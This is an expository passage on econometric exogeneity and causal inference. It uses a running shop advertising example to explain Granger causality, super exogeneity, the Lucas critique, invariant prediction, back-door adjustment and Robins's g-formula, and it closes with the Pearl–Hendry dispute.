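### When Granger noncausality has structural meaning

Halbert White and his co-authors worked out the conditions under which the inference from prediction to causation is sound. Write the sales equation with a delayed effect,

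y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·x(t−1) + ε(t),

where b is the causal effect of last week's advertising. In their terms, advertising structurally causes sales if b is not zero. Let W stand for other observed variables, called covariates. Advertising is conditionally exogenous if x(t−1) is independent of ε(t), given y(t−1) and W. The best forecast of sales is then

a·y(t−1) + b·x(t−1) + E[ε(t) | y(t−1), W],

and the last term does not involve advertising. If b = 0, past advertising therefore adds nothing to the forecast. If b is not zero, it does. White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, proved this equivalence in a general setting: given conditional exogeneity, Granger causality holds if and only if structural causality does. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) connects the same idea of direct causation to Pearl's framework.

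The equivalence explains the earlier failures. When demand reached sales a week late, b was 0 and the error contained z(t−1). Advertising was related to that error, which produced the Granger causality. In the example with the rival, b was 1, but the error contained −2k(t−1), which cancelled the effect. The test gives the right answer in both cases if W includes demand in the first and the rival's advertising in the second.

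White and Pettenuzzo show that when x is known to have no effect on y, x Granger-causes y exactly when conditional exogeneity fails. An analyst who knows from outside the data that x cannot affect y can therefore infer a hidden common cause if x predicts y. For example, orange juice prices do not affect the weather, so their ability to predict freezes shows that they are related to causes of the weather that the analyst left out.

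Their theorem excludes the case in which past sales and the covariates completely determine advertising. In the street closure example, x = s, so no regression can separate the effect of advertising from that of the closure. The theorem also bears on a 1998 claim by Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon that policy is unlikely to be effective without Granger causality from the instrument to the target. White and Pettenuzzo reply that this claim depends on the 1998 paper's assumption that the shocks are independent over time. Without such an assumption, Granger causality may only indicate that exogeneity has failed.

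The choice of covariates remains difficult. White and Pettenuzzo recommend variables that stand in for the hidden causes in ε, including later values, since an unrecorded cause may leave traces afterwards. But W should not contain anything that past x influences. If advertising works by bringing people into the shop, a regression that includes the number of visitors could show no effect of advertising on sales. Similarly, in the money study, if the quantity of money influences income through the interest rate, adding the rate to the regression will remove money's predictive power even though money matters. Adding the rate corrects a mistake if it is a common cause of money and income, but the regression alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

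An analyst also cannot always learn from the data whether conditional exogeneity holds. A shop with no hidden demand, b = 0.5 and luck with variance 1.5 would produce the same distribution of data as the shop in which demand arrived late and advertising had no effect. No Granger test can distinguish the two, just as no exogeneity test could distinguish the earlier pair without an instrument.

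## Policy changes and super exogeneity

The slope of a forecasting regression can change even if customers respond to advertising exactly as before. In the shop with hidden demand, y = x + 2z + u and x = αz + v, so the slope of sales on advertising is

1 + 2α/(α² + 1).

With α = 1, the slope is 2. If a new manager responds three times as strongly to demand, α = 3 and the slope falls to 1.6, because an extra unit of advertising now goes with 0.3 units of extra demand instead of 0.5. With α = 0, as under the lottery, the slope equals the true effect, which is 1 in all three cases.

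An analyst may not notice the change from α = 1 to α = 3, because the old slope of 2 gives a mean squared error of 3 under both managers. Only a regression on the new data would show that a slope of 1.6 reduces the error to 1.4.

### Lucas's critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned this problem into a general objection to using econometric models to compare policies. He assumed that the equations of such a model describe people's best decision rules. These rules depend on how the series that matter to people behave, and a new policy changes how some of those series behave. Lucas concluded that any change in policy "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". The standard example is the Phillips curve, a regression that links inflation to unemployment. A government might accept higher inflation in the hope of lower unemployment, but once workers and employers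 expect the inflation, they build it into wages and the old relation breaks down.

Engle, Hendry and Richard considered the case in which y responds to the value of x that people expect. Suppose regular customers plan their shopping around the advertised offers they expect, m(t), so that

y(t) = βm(t) + u(t).

Advertising carries over from week to week by the rule x(t) = θx(t−1) + v(t). Customers who know the rule expect θx(t−1), so

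y(t) = βθx(t−1) + u(t).

With β = 1 and θ = 0.8, a regression of sales on last week's advertising gives a slope of 0.8. If the shop switches to short campaigns, with θ = 0.2, the slope drops to 0.2 because customers' expectations change. Their response to expected advertising stays the same.

Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, give a more general form, in which y can also respond to surprises. If it responds by β to the expected part of x and by b to the unexpected part, then

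y(t) = βm(t) + b[x(t) − m(t)] + ε(t) = bx(t) + (β − b)m(t) + ε(t).

When b = β, expectations drop out and the equation stays the same however the shop sets its advertising. When b and β differ, each unit rise in average advertising that customers foresee shifts the regression of y on x by β − b.

In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, Hendry (2000) disputes most steps of Lucas's argument. People can work out the best forecast only if they know the process that generates the series, and nobody knows it when levels shift without warning. Sensible people might therefore use a simple rule, such as expecting the same advertising as last week. In the example, sales would then be βx(t−1) + u(t), and the coefficient would be β whether θ is 0.8 or 0.2. Hendry also objects that Lucas did not distinguish between a government setting a policy variable to a new value under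 its existing rule and changing the rule itself. Only a change of rule raises Lucas's problem.

Simple forecasting rules do not protect a model against every change. If the shop began to advertise only in alternate weeks, customers who expected each week to match the last would be wrong every time and would probably learn the pattern. Hendry accepts that a change in the type of process, such as a price level that starts to accelerate, could make people change how they forecast.

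The evidence for the Lucas critique is thin. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) reviewed all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found almost none that supported the critique with data. But the changes Lucas described may be hard to detect, as in the shop example, where the forecast error did not change. Hendry offers this as a possible reason for the missing evidence. Economists still disagree about how to interpret and apply the critique, according to *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues).

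### Invariance and super exogeneity

The joint distribution of y and x can be split into a conditional model of y given x, with parameters λ1, and a marginal model of x, with parameters λ2. A parameter is structurally invariant under a class of interventions if it keeps its value when those interventions change λ2. The variable x is super exogenous if it is weakly exogenous for the parameters of interest and λ1 is structurally invariant. Hendry and Santos stress that no real process is invariant to every possible change, so a claim of super exogeneity has to name the changes it covers.

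Invariance to policy changes is a stronger condition than constancy over time. If the shop kept the same manager for ten years, the slope of 2 would stay constant throughout, but it would still fall to 1.6 when the new manager arrived. If the analyst had data on demand, the regression of sales on advertising and demand would have coefficients of 1 and 2 under either manager. In that regression, advertising is super exogenous with respect to changes in α.

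Weak exogeneity does not guarantee invariance. It concerns estimation in a sample from one regime, and does not require λ1 to stay constant when somebody changes λ2. In the shop with hidden demand, advertising is weakly exogenous for the slope of 2, yet the slope changes with α. Pollock makes the same distinction between structural regressions, whose parameters should stay constant when the way x arises changes, and purely statistical ones, whose parameters stay constant only as long as the joint distribution does.

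Invariance does not guarantee weak exogeneity either. In the shop with feedback and no hidden demand, ρ and β stay the same however the manager reacts to last week's sales, so the conditional model is invariant to changes in φ. But advertising is not weakly exogenous for the persistence of luck, ρ + βφ.

### Finding a break in x and looking for it in y

Tests of super exogeneity use past changes in the behavior of x. The analyst first fits a model of x and looks for dates at which it breaks down, then adds variables marking those dates to the model of y given x. If x is super exogenous, the added variables should have no effect in that model.

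Suppose head office adds 5 units to the shop's weekly advertising budget from some date on, while the manager still responds to demand with α = 1. Advertising is now x = 5 + z + v, so a week with advertising of 5 no longer suggests high demand. The expected value of z given x is (x − 5)/2, and expected sales are

x + 2 · (x − 5)/2 = 2x − 5.

A variable that equals 0 before the change and 1 after it therefore gets a coefficient of −5 in the sales regression, and the test rejects super exogeneity. In the other shop described earlier, which has a true effect of 2 and no hidden demand, expected sales are 2x both before and after the change, and the coefficient is 0. Data from the two shops had the same distribution before the budget changed, so only data from after the change can distinguish them.

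The budget change works like an instrument. In the shop with hidden demand, it raises advertising and sales by 5 each on average, and the ratio of these increases is the true effect, 1. Like any instrument, it requires the assumption that nothing else shifted sales at the same date. If head office raised the budget because a new housing estate was about to bring in customers, the sales regression would shift even if advertising were exogenous in every other respect. Pearl equates super exogeneity with the absence of confounding, but a rejection of super exogeneity can also result from an event like the housing estate.

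Analysts do not always know when x changed, so Hendry and Santos automated the search with a method they call impulse saturation. They create one indicator variable for every observation, which equals 1 on that date and 0 otherwise. A regression cannot include as many indicators as there are observations, so the simplest version tries half of them at a time, keeps the significant ones from each half and then tests these together. With 100 observations and a 1 percent significance level, about one indicator is kept by chance. Hendry and Santos then add the indicators kept in the model of x to the model of y given x, and use an F-test to check whether the indicators' coefficients there are all zero.

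In simulations with 50 to 300 observations, the test rejected true super exogeneity about as often as it should, even when the average or variance of x changed sharply. With 50 observations, it rejected slightly too rarely because the first stage sometimes found no indicators.

To measure how often the test detects a failure, Hendry and Santos simulated a system in which y responds to surprises in x with a coefficient of 2 and to the expected part of x with a coefficient of β. The average of x shifts once and stays at its new level for the last 50 of 300 observations, or the last 20 of 100. The table shows the percentage of samples in which the test rejected super exogeneity at the 2.5 percent significance level. The last two columns are for an analyst who knows the dates of the shift in advance.

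| Shift in x, in standard deviations | 300 observations, β = 1 | 300 observations, β = 1.5 | 100 observations, β = 1 | 100 observations, β = 1.5 | 100, dates known, β = 1 | 100, dates known, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 99 | 40 |
| 2 | 61 | 22 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 93 |
| 3 | 100 | 95 | 72 | 43 | 100 | 99 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 99 |

With 100 observations, a shift of two standard deviations and β = 1, the automatic test detects a failure of super exogeneity in 10% of samples, while a test at the known dates detects it in all of them. Most of the power is lost in the first stage, which misses moderate shifts because it tests each date separately. An analyst who knows from company records or legislation when a policy changed should mark those dates by hand.

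If the behaviour of x never changes, there are no breaks to transfer and the test has no power. It also has little power when x changes in ways that leave the averages the same. Hendry and Santos simulated two linked series and changed every coefficient after observation 75 of 100, choosing new values that kept the long-run averages the same. A standard constancy test at the 1 percent level detected the change in fewer than 15 percent of samples. When they changed only the intercepts, by a far smaller amount, the test detected the change almost every time. In a similar simulation, Hendry found that a model fitted across an undetected break averaged the two regimes and sometimes gave the wrong sign for the response of one series to another.

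A relation can also survive every change in the record and fail at the next one. Let the manager in the shop with hidden demand also react to last week's sales, so that x(t) = φy(t−1) + z(t) + v(t). The regression of sales on advertising and last week's sales is then

y(t) = 2x(t) + (ρ − φ)y(t−1) + error.

The slope on advertising remains 2 for any value of φ, so it does not change when managers revise their reaction to past sales. It would fall to 1 if a lottery set the budget. An analyst who had seen only the first kind of change might therefore mistakenly trust the slope under a new budget rule.

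### The demand for money in the United Kingdom

Economists have tested these ideas most often on the demand for money, the amount of cash and bank deposits people choose to hold given their spending, inflation and interest rates. If people's behaviour depended on forecasts of these variables, an equation for money demand should have broken down in the 1970s, when British inflation and interest rates fluctuated sharply.

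Hendry and Santos used 104 quarters of British data, from 1964 to 1989, on the narrow measure of money, M1. They modelled total expenditure, inflation and the interest rate separately, with a significance level of 1 percent, and found ten quarters that the models could not explain. Adding an indicator for each of these quarters to the money equation gave an F-statistic of 1.28, well short of significance. At a looser level of 2.5 percent, the three models retained 37 indicators, and the F-statistic of 1.67 was just significant at the 5 percent level. Hendry and Santos conclude that there is minimal evidence against super exogeneity, and suggest that people were using simple forecasting rules of the kind Hendry describes.

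That reading is reasonable, but the evidence does not strongly confirm it. Each indicator marks a single quarter, whereas the simulated shifts lasted for twenty observations or more, so the power figures in the table do not apply here. Only the second quarter of 1973, when Britain introduced value-added tax, appeared both in the money equation's own list of outliers and in the models of the other variables. A new tax could disturb prices and money holdings together, which is the housing-estate problem again. The data stop in 1989 because large building societies, which are mutual mortgage lenders, then began to convert into banks, and their deposits became part of M1. The equation had held through two oil crises, but it could not have been expected to hold after a change in what the series measured.

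Which variable an equation conditions on also matters. Hendry and Ericsson (1989), in *An Econometric Analysis of UK Money Demand In Monetary Trends*, re-examined the annual data of Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz and obtained a money equation with constant coefficients. The coefficients were constant only given current prices, so they interpreted the equation as a model of money and not of prices. Inverting such an equation usually destroys its stability. Suppose y = x + u, where u has variance 1. The slope of y on x is 1 however much x varies. The slope of x on y is Var(x)/(Var(x) + 1), which is 0.5 if x has variance 1 and 0.8 if it has variance 4. Similarly, if an economist inverted the money equation to predict prices from the quantity of money, the coefficient would change whenever prices became more volatile. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic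 Policy Analysis*, use a small model of British money demand to illustrate what exogeneity implies for inverting equations and for the Lucas critique.

### Causal models that forecast badly

A model can capture the effect of x correctly and still forecast worse than a model with no causal variables. Hendry argues that the usual presumption in favour of causal variables holds only if the model exactly matches the process that generates the data, which no macroeconomic model does. In his analysis, the most damaging mismatch is a shift in the average level of a series.

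When the shop sets advertising by lottery, sales are y = x + 2z + u, with no link between x and z. The causal model forecasts sales as x and has a mean squared error of 5. A rival then opens nearby, and average sales fall permanently by 5 units. Advertising works as well as before, but the causal model now overpredicts by 5 units a week on average. A forecaster who repeats last week's sales makes that mistake only in the first week. The table adds a third method, which starts from last week's sales and adds the effect of the change in advertising, x(t) − x(t−1).

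| Forecast | Error before the rival opens | Error in the opening week | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Last week's sales | 14 | 39 | 14 |
| Last week's sales plus the effect of the change in advertising | 10 | 35 | 10 |

The causal model is the most accurate before the shift and the least accurate after it. If the shift had been smaller than 3 units, the model would still have beaten the forecast that repeats last week's sales. The third method amounts to adding last week's error to the causal forecast, which forecasters call an intercept correction. It still works after the shift, but in ordinary weeks it doubles the error because it adds last week's random variation to this week's forecast.

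None of this affects what the causal model implies about policy. One more unit of advertising still brings one more unit of sales, and the forecast that repeats last week's sales leaves out advertising, so it cannot show the effect of changing it. Hendry therefore recommends against choosing policy models by their forecasting record, and proposes combining a robust forecast with the policy response from an econometric model, as the third method does. If forecast failures do not count against a policy model, however, the analyst needs other evidence that its effects are right.

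Hendry reports a 1997 test of the Norwegian central bank's model by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen. Over a horizon of twelve quarters, the bank's model forecast well, and a naive rule that assumed the latest growth rates would continue did worst. When they split the same period into three stretches of four quarters, so that more forecasts began just after a shift, the naive rule was most often the most accurate method. The comparison if anything favoured the bank's model, because it used the actual future values of its exogenous variables, which no forecaster would have had at the time.

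### From stable relations to causes

The super exogeneity test starts with a proposed model and checks whether it still holds when x changes. In *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) instead search for sets of variables whose relation to the target stays the same across regimes, and use that stability as evidence about which variables are causes. They reason that if nobody interferes with the target directly, its distribution given all its direct causes does not change when other parts of the system do.

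Suppose sales are y = x + u, where x is advertising and there is no hidden demand. The shop also records how many carrier bags it hands out, w = y + e. Bags are an effect of sales, but the shop knows their number before it adds up its sales. Both u and e have variance 1. Advertising has variance 1 in one regime and 4 in another. In each regime, the analyst fits the best prediction of sales from each possible set of variables.

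| Variables used | Advertising has variance 1 | Advertising has variance 4 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error variance 2 | 0, error variance 5 | No |
| Advertising | x, error variance 1 | x, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Bags | 0.67w, error variance 0.67 | 0.83w, error variance 0.83 | No |
| Both | 0.5x + 0.5w, error variance 0.5 | 0.5x + 0.5w, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

Two sets pass. The method reports only the variables that belong to every passing set, which here leaves advertising. With tests at the 5 percent level, the set of true causes passes with a probability of at least 95 percent, and whenever it passes, this rule ensures that every reported variable is a true cause. Accepting extra sets by mistake can only shorten the list. The same rule means that the method often reports nothing, as happens when the regimes do not differ and every set passes, including the empty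 one.

Advertising and bags together predict sales better than advertising alone, so a forecaster would use both. But if the shop starts to count bags carelessly, so that e has variance 4, the original weights are no longer the best ones. The best prediction becomes 0.8x + 0.2w, while the prediction from advertising alone does not change.

The original method requires the analyst to assign each observation to a regime. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2019), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, removed this requirement for time series by using the order of the observations to test whether a candidate set predicts equally well, with the same coefficients, throughout the sample. The method can find effects within a single period, such as advertising that works in the same week, which a Granger test on past values misses. They applied it to monetary policy.

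Hidden common causes are a serious problem. When α goes from 1 to 3 in the shop with hidden demand, both the slope of sales on advertising and the variance of sales change. Neither advertising nor the empty set passes the invariance test, so the analyst learns that something is missing but not whether advertising matters. The analyst also cannot define regimes by the target, because sorting weeks into good and bad by their sales would change the relation between sales and advertising even if advertising were the only cause.

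For economic series, the requirement that nothing acts on the target directly may be the hardest to meet. When the rival opens nearby, average sales fall by 5 at any given level of advertising, so every candidate set fails the test, including the true set of causes. Hendry identifies such shifts as the main reason economic forecasts fail. An analyst who knows when the rival opened can add the opening as a variable, but must then decide, before using the method, which breaks affect the target directly and which affect its causes.

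## Exogeneity in causal inference

To find causes from changes between regimes, an analyst must first decide which of those changes act on sales directly. She can write these decisions down as a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The three arrows in the graph of the shop with hidden demand run from demand z to advertising x, from z to sales y, and from x to y.

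In this framework, x is exogenous for y if

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x),

which is Pearl's formula for causal exogeneity.

### Back-door paths and adjustment

In this shop, advertising (x) and sales (y) move together partly because advertising raises sales and partly because demand (z) raises both, which creates the path x ← z → y. A path between x and y that starts with an arrow into x is a back-door path. If no such path is open, x is exogenous for y. The lottery made advertising exogenous by removing the arrow from z to x.

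Without a lottery, an analyst with data on demand can close the path by adjusting for z. She predicts sales for each combination of advertising and demand, then averages over demand in its usual proportions:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summed over z.

The conditional forecast averages the same predictions but weights them by P(z | x), the distribution of demand in weeks with that much advertising. In the shop example, expected sales given advertising x and demand z are x + 2z. Demand averages 0 over all weeks, so the adjusted forecast is x, while the conditional forecast is 2x.

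According to the back-door criterion, a set of variables is suitable for adjustment if it blocks every back-door path and contains no effects of x. Adjusting for an effect of x can bias the estimate. In the earlier example, advertising raised sales by one unit and there was no hidden demand, but the coefficient on advertising was 0.5 when the regression included the number of carrier bags, which is an effect of advertising.

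The set can omit the common cause. Suppose the manager can't observe demand and relies on a weekly report of hotel bookings, r = z + e, where e is noise of variance 1. She sets x = r + v. Regressing sales on advertising alone gives a slope of 1.67. Adding r brings the slope to 1, because the only back-door path, x ← r ← z → y, runs through the report. An analyst who can't measure demand may therefore need only the documents the manager had when she chose the budget.

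In a time series, the target's own past often creates a back-door path. In the shop example with feedback and no hidden demand, again with ρ = 0.5, φ = 0.4 and β = 1, the path x(t) ← y(t−1) → y(t) is open, so regressing sales on advertising alone gives a coefficient of 1.78. Including last week's sales in the regression blocks the path and gives the true effect, 1.

Adding variables can also open a path. Suppose the owner advertises more when she has spare time, q, and street works, s, reduce sales:

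x = q + v, y = x − 2s + u.

The local newspaper mentions the shop more often when the owner has spare time to talk to reporters (q) and when street works make news (s), so the number of mentions is n = q + s. A regression of sales on advertising alone correctly gives a slope of 1, because spare time and street works are unrelated. Among weeks with the same number of mentions, however, more spare time means fewer street works. Weeks with more advertising then also tend to have fewer street works, so adding n to the regression raises the slope to 1.67. A path on which two arrows meet at one variable is closed unless the analyst adjusts for that variable or one of its effects.

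### Unconfoundedness

The same condition has a version without graphs. For each week, consider what sales would be at every possible level of advertising, a. Write y(t; a) for these potential outcomes. In the shop with hidden demand,

y(t; a) = a + 2z(t) + u(t).

Only one of them occurs, the one for the level that the shop actually chose.

Advertising is unconfounded, or ignorable, given certain variables if, among weeks with the same values of those variables, x(t) is independent of y(t; a) for every a. Advertising and actual sales can still be dependent. Under the lottery, actual sales rise with advertising because advertising works, but the draw gives no information about what sales would have been at any particular level of advertising. In the shop with hidden demand, the covariance between x(t) and y(t; a) is 2, so advertising is confounded. Among weeks with the same demand, advertising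 varies only with whim and potential sales vary only with luck, so advertising is unconfounded given z.

Unconfoundedness turns a prediction into a causal statement in two steps:

E[y(t) | x(t) = a, z(t)] = E[y(t; a) | x(t) = a, z(t)] = E[y(t; a) | z(t)].

The first equality holds because actual sales equal potential sales at the chosen level of advertising. The second holds because, once demand is known, the choice of a gives no further information about potential sales. The data must also contain different levels of advertising at the same level of demand, which would not happen if the manager always spent exactly z.

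For a linear system, this is close to the earlier condition on the error term, since the potential outcome equals *a* plus the error of the equation with the true effect.

### Four ways to assign advertising over time

This week's sales can depend on advertising in every earlier week, so in a time series each potential outcome corresponds to a whole history of advertising. Jacob Carlson and Neil Shephard develop this idea in *When are time series predictions causal?* by defining a "potential system". In each period, the system generates features, then an assignment, then an outcome, which for the shop could be recorded demand, advertising and sales. The assignment can depend on everything in the past, on the current features and on noise. If the shop either advertises or doesn't each week, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 potential sales figures over three weeks, and the analyst observes three.

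The system does not allow sales to depend on future advertising. Orange juice traders can raise the price before a freeze without violating this restriction, because they react to a forecast that already exists. As Hendry notes, expectations rest on past information, so their influence on the present comes from the past. Similarly, if the shop announces next week's campaign and customers put off their purchases, the analyst should treat the announcement as the assignment and date it to this week.

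A causal effect in the system compares two futures, one in which somebody sets this week's advertising to a and one in which they set it to a′. In both, everything afterwards, including later advertising, follows the usual rules. The effect at horizon h is the difference in sales h weeks later. Carlson and Shephard give four conditions under which the difference between the predictions for x(t) = a and x(t) = a′ equals an average of this effect.

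| This week's advertising is random | Both predictions also use | Their difference equals the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outright | Nothing else | Over all possible histories |
| Given this week's features | This week's features | At those features |
| Given the past | All past data | After that history |
| Given both | This week's features and all past data | At those features after that history |

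"Random" here means independent of all the potential futures the analyst is comparing. A weekly lottery with fresh draws satisfies the condition in the first row. The second row covers a manager who sets budgets by looking only at this week's festival calendar, provided that the budgets are otherwise independent from week to week. The third row covers a manager who reacts to last week's sales, and the fourth covers one who uses both sales and the calendar. Econometricians usually call the effect in the first row an impulse response function and the one in the third a generalized impulse response function.

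A random budget does not always satisfy the first condition. Suppose the shop spends half of last week's budget plus a new random amount, and half of each week's sales carry over. Demand and sales never influence the budget, so advertising is strictly exogenous in the ARX equation. But a week of high advertising tends to follow another, and some of the earlier week's effect is still present. Comparing weeks by current advertising alone therefore gives a slope of 1.33 instead of 1. The error disappears when both predictions also use the past.

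In a linear system like the shop's, one more unit of advertising has the same effect every week, so the four averages are equal. The four differences between predictions can still be unequal, as 1.33 and 1 are here. When the effect varies, the averages differ, and the analyst can get the overall effect by averaging the effects for particular features and histories.

The fourth condition restricts the assignment rule the least, but it still requires the manager's discretionary choices to be unrelated to unexplained variation in sales, given the recorded data. Unrecorded demand that affects both would violate it.

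If the shop knows exactly how it randomized, it can test for an effect without a model of sales. Suppose a coin toss decides each week whether to advertise. If advertising has no effect at all, sales would have been the same under any sequence of tosses. The owner can test this by simulating thousands of sequences, computing the difference in average sales between weeks with and without advertising for each one, and checking whether the actual difference is unusually large. Carlson and Shephard extend this method to advertising rules that depend on past data. The analyst then has to know or estimate the rule, because a different sequence of advertising could have changed the data the manager responded to.

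### Total and direct effects

When the manager reacts to sales, advertising this week changes advertising next week. In the shop with ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, one more unit of advertising raises this week's sales by 1. Next week, 0.5 of that increase carries over, and the manager spends 0.4 more on advertising, which adds 0.4 to sales. The total effect on next week's sales is therefore 0.9. The direct effect, with next week's advertising held at what it would otherwise have been, is 0.5.

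Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different decisions. An extra unit this week has the total effect if the manager keeps her rule, and the direct effect if next week's budget is already fixed. If the manager instead cut advertising after good weeks, with φ = −0.5, the total effect next week would be zero and the direct effect would still be 0.5.

A regression of next week's sales on this week's advertising and last week's sales gives the total effect, 0.9. To get the direct effect, an analyst might add next week's advertising to the regression. The coefficient on this week's advertising is then 0.43 instead of the true direct effect of 0.5, and the coefficient on next week's advertising is 1.17 instead of 1. The coefficients are biased because next week's advertising partly reflects the manager's reaction to this week's luck, and some of that luck carries over into next week's sales.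 Adding this week's sales as well would remove the bias from the coefficient on next week's advertising. But the coefficient on this week's advertising would fall to zero, because all of its effect on next week passes through this week's sales.

### When earlier advertising changes the confounder

The epidemiologist James Robins identified this problem in the 1980s in studies of workers exposed to a hazard over many years. Earlier exposure affected workers' health, and health affected later exposure because workers who fell ill tended to leave the job.

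A small experiment shows the size of the error. A retail chain runs 800 two-week trials in its shops. In the first week, half of the shops, chosen at random, advertise. The first week is good in 3/4 of the trials with advertising and 1/4 of those without. For the second week, the managers choose to advertise in 1/4 of cases after a good week and 3/4 after a poor one. Sales in the second week are 18 after a good week and 10 after a poor one, plus 4 if the shop advertises again.

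| First week | Result | Trials | Advertised in second week | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised | Good | 300 | 75 | 225 |
| Advertised | Poor | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Did not | Good | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Did not | Poor | 300 | 225 | 75 |

If every shop advertised in both weeks, average sales in the second week would be 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 10 + 4 = 20. If no shop ever advertised, average sales that week would be 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 10 = 12. The effect of advertising in both weeks is therefore 8.

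Comparing the trials that happened to follow these two plans gives a different answer. Among the 150 trials with advertising in both weeks, half had a good first week, so sales averaged 14 + 4 = 18. Among the 150 with no advertising, half also had a good first week, and sales averaged 14. The difference is 4 because the managers' reactions left the two groups with the same mix of good and poor weeks.

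Adjusting for the first week's result doesn't help. After a good first week, sales were 22 with advertising in both weeks and 18 with none. After a poor one, they were 14 and 10. The difference is again 4, this time because the comparison holds fixed the improvement that the first week's advertising produced.

Robins's g-formula predicts second-week sales separately after good and poor first weeks, then averages the predictions in the proportions that the first week's plan would produce. With advertising, 3/4 of first weeks are good and 1/4 are poor, which gives an average of 20. Without it, the proportions are reversed and the average is 12. Alternatively, the analyst can weight each trial by one over the probability of the manager's decision. The 75 trials with two weeks of advertising and a good first week then count as 300, and the 75 with a poor first week count as 100, which restores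 the original mix. Both methods work only if the managers' decisions are random given what the analyst has recorded.

The potential system allows for this structure because past assignments can change later features, which can change later assignments. An analyst who wants only the total effect of a single week's advertising avoids the trap, because adjusting for what happened before that week is enough. In the experiment, the first week's lot raised average sales in the second week from 14.5 to 17.5. This total effect of 3 is smaller than the direct effect of 4 because managers advertised less after good weeks.

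### Pearl's dispute with Engle, Hendry and Richard

Engle, Hendry and Richard defined exogeneity through the joint distribution of the observed series and its parameters. Pearl objects that a joint distribution contains no causal information. The earlier example of two shops supports his objection, because their data had the same distribution even though advertising had different effects.

Pearl asked many econometricians two questions. What does knowing that x is super exogenous let somebody do or infer that they otherwise could not? And could somebody with a complete model, with every parameter known to ten digits, decide whether x is super exogenous? He reports two kinds of answer. Some econometricians said that the 1983 paper was ambiguous and that super exogeneity no longer played any role. Others said that the paper was one of the most important in econometrics but that answering his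 questions would take volumes.

Pearl's own answer is that super exogeneity is the absence of confounding, meaning that x is independent of all the error terms that affect y. Anyone with the full model can check this by inspection, and an experiment can test it. If x is super exogenous, the ordinary conditional distribution of y given x can be used to predict what will happen to y if someone sets x. Pearl's 2010 text is an unfinished draft. One heading is a placeholder, and the final example, which follows a formal definition of invariance, has a title but no content.

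The best reply from Hendry's side is that the 1983 definition does not rely on a single fixed distribution. In Hendry's account, the parameters of the data generating process reflect how people make decisions and can change between regimes. Super exogeneity is a claim about which parameters stay constant when others change. The two shops looked alike in one regime, but raising the average budget shifted the sales regression in only one of them. This also answers Pearl's first question, because an official who knows that a policy instrument is super exogenous can use the old relation to predict the effect of a planned change in its level.

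Super exogeneity and the absence of confounding coincide in these shops, but advertising can be unconfounded without being super exogenous. Suppose customers respond to advertising only when it surprises them, and the shop sets each week's budget by lottery around a fixed average. Advertising is unconfounded, and one more unit in a single week raises sales by 1. If the shop raises the average by 5 and customers learn to expect it, sales don't change in the long run. Advertising is therefore not super exogenous for a change in the average budget. Pearl could answer that expected advertising belongs in the graph. Across regimes, the average budget affects both advertising and, through customers' expectations, sales, so it is a common cause of the two.

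Super exogeneity can also hold when Pearl's equality fails. When the manager with hidden demand also reacted to last week's sales, the slope stayed at 2 however that reaction changed, although demand still confounded advertising. Super exogeneity holds for this slope if it covers only changes of that kind, but Pearl's equality fails because do(x) replaces the whole assignment rule. For this reason, Leamer thought the definition should name the family of changes it covers.

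Leamer's more serious objection was to the weak exogeneity that super exogeneity includes. Imagine a head office that already knows how well advertising works, and spends more when it works better:

y = βx + u, x = βw + v,

where w is the funds available each week, and u and v are independent. Setting x by hand leaves the first equation unchanged, so advertising is exogenous in Leamer's sense and in Pearl's. But it is not weakly exogenous, because the second equation also contains information about β. Leamer thought that this confused the question of what would happen after a change with the question of how to estimate efficiently.

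The remaining dispute is about where the causal assumption enters. Hendry can show that a relation broke or survived when the budget changed, but to interpret this, he has to assume that nothing else, such as the new housing estate in the earlier example, affected sales at the same time. No probability distribution can establish that assumption, so Pearl is right that the definition needs a causal premise. But Pearl's graph also comes from outside the data, and if it wrongly omitted an arrow from demand to advertising, the slope of 2 would look causal. A change in the budget could expose that mistake, which is a strong argument for Hendry's tests whichever definition one prefers.

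### Causal claims from vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression predicts each of several series from the past of all of them. In the 1980s, economists used these models to draw conclusions about policy with little economic theory. Leamer accepted that the models were useful for forecasting and description, but when he asked whether they could support causal inferences without prior theory, his answer was "quite clearly no". If somebody has tried the policy change itself, the observed correlations are enough. Otherwise, theory has to justify treating the data as if they came from such a trial.

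The difficulty appears when the analyst asks how an unexpected rise in advertising affects sales. In the shop with hidden demand and no carry-over, the forecast errors of the two series are correlated, so the analyst has to decide how to divide the common part. A common method is to put the series in order and attribute the common part to the first. The estimated effect of an unexpected unit of advertising on sales in the same week is then 2 if advertising comes first and 0 if sales come first. Both versions fit the data equally well, but the true effect is 1. Hendry similarly objects that a model's residuals match the economy's real shocks only if the model is the process that generated the data.

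Leamer was also sceptical of the older approach, which relied on instruments. He imagines a city whose statistician finds that fires do more damage when more firefighters attend. The city sends more firefighters to bad fires, so the potential damage z is a common cause of firefighters x and damage y. A consultant who can't measure z uses each district's firefighting capacity as an instrument. The next consultant objects that risky districts have more capacity and uses property values instead. Another objects that owners like to live near fire stations and uses a strike by firefighters, and yet another suspects that the strikers chose the districts with the most to lose. Leamer wanted economists to express their doubts about such assumptions as probabilities and to show how far their conclusions depend on those assumptions.

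### External is not the same as exogenous

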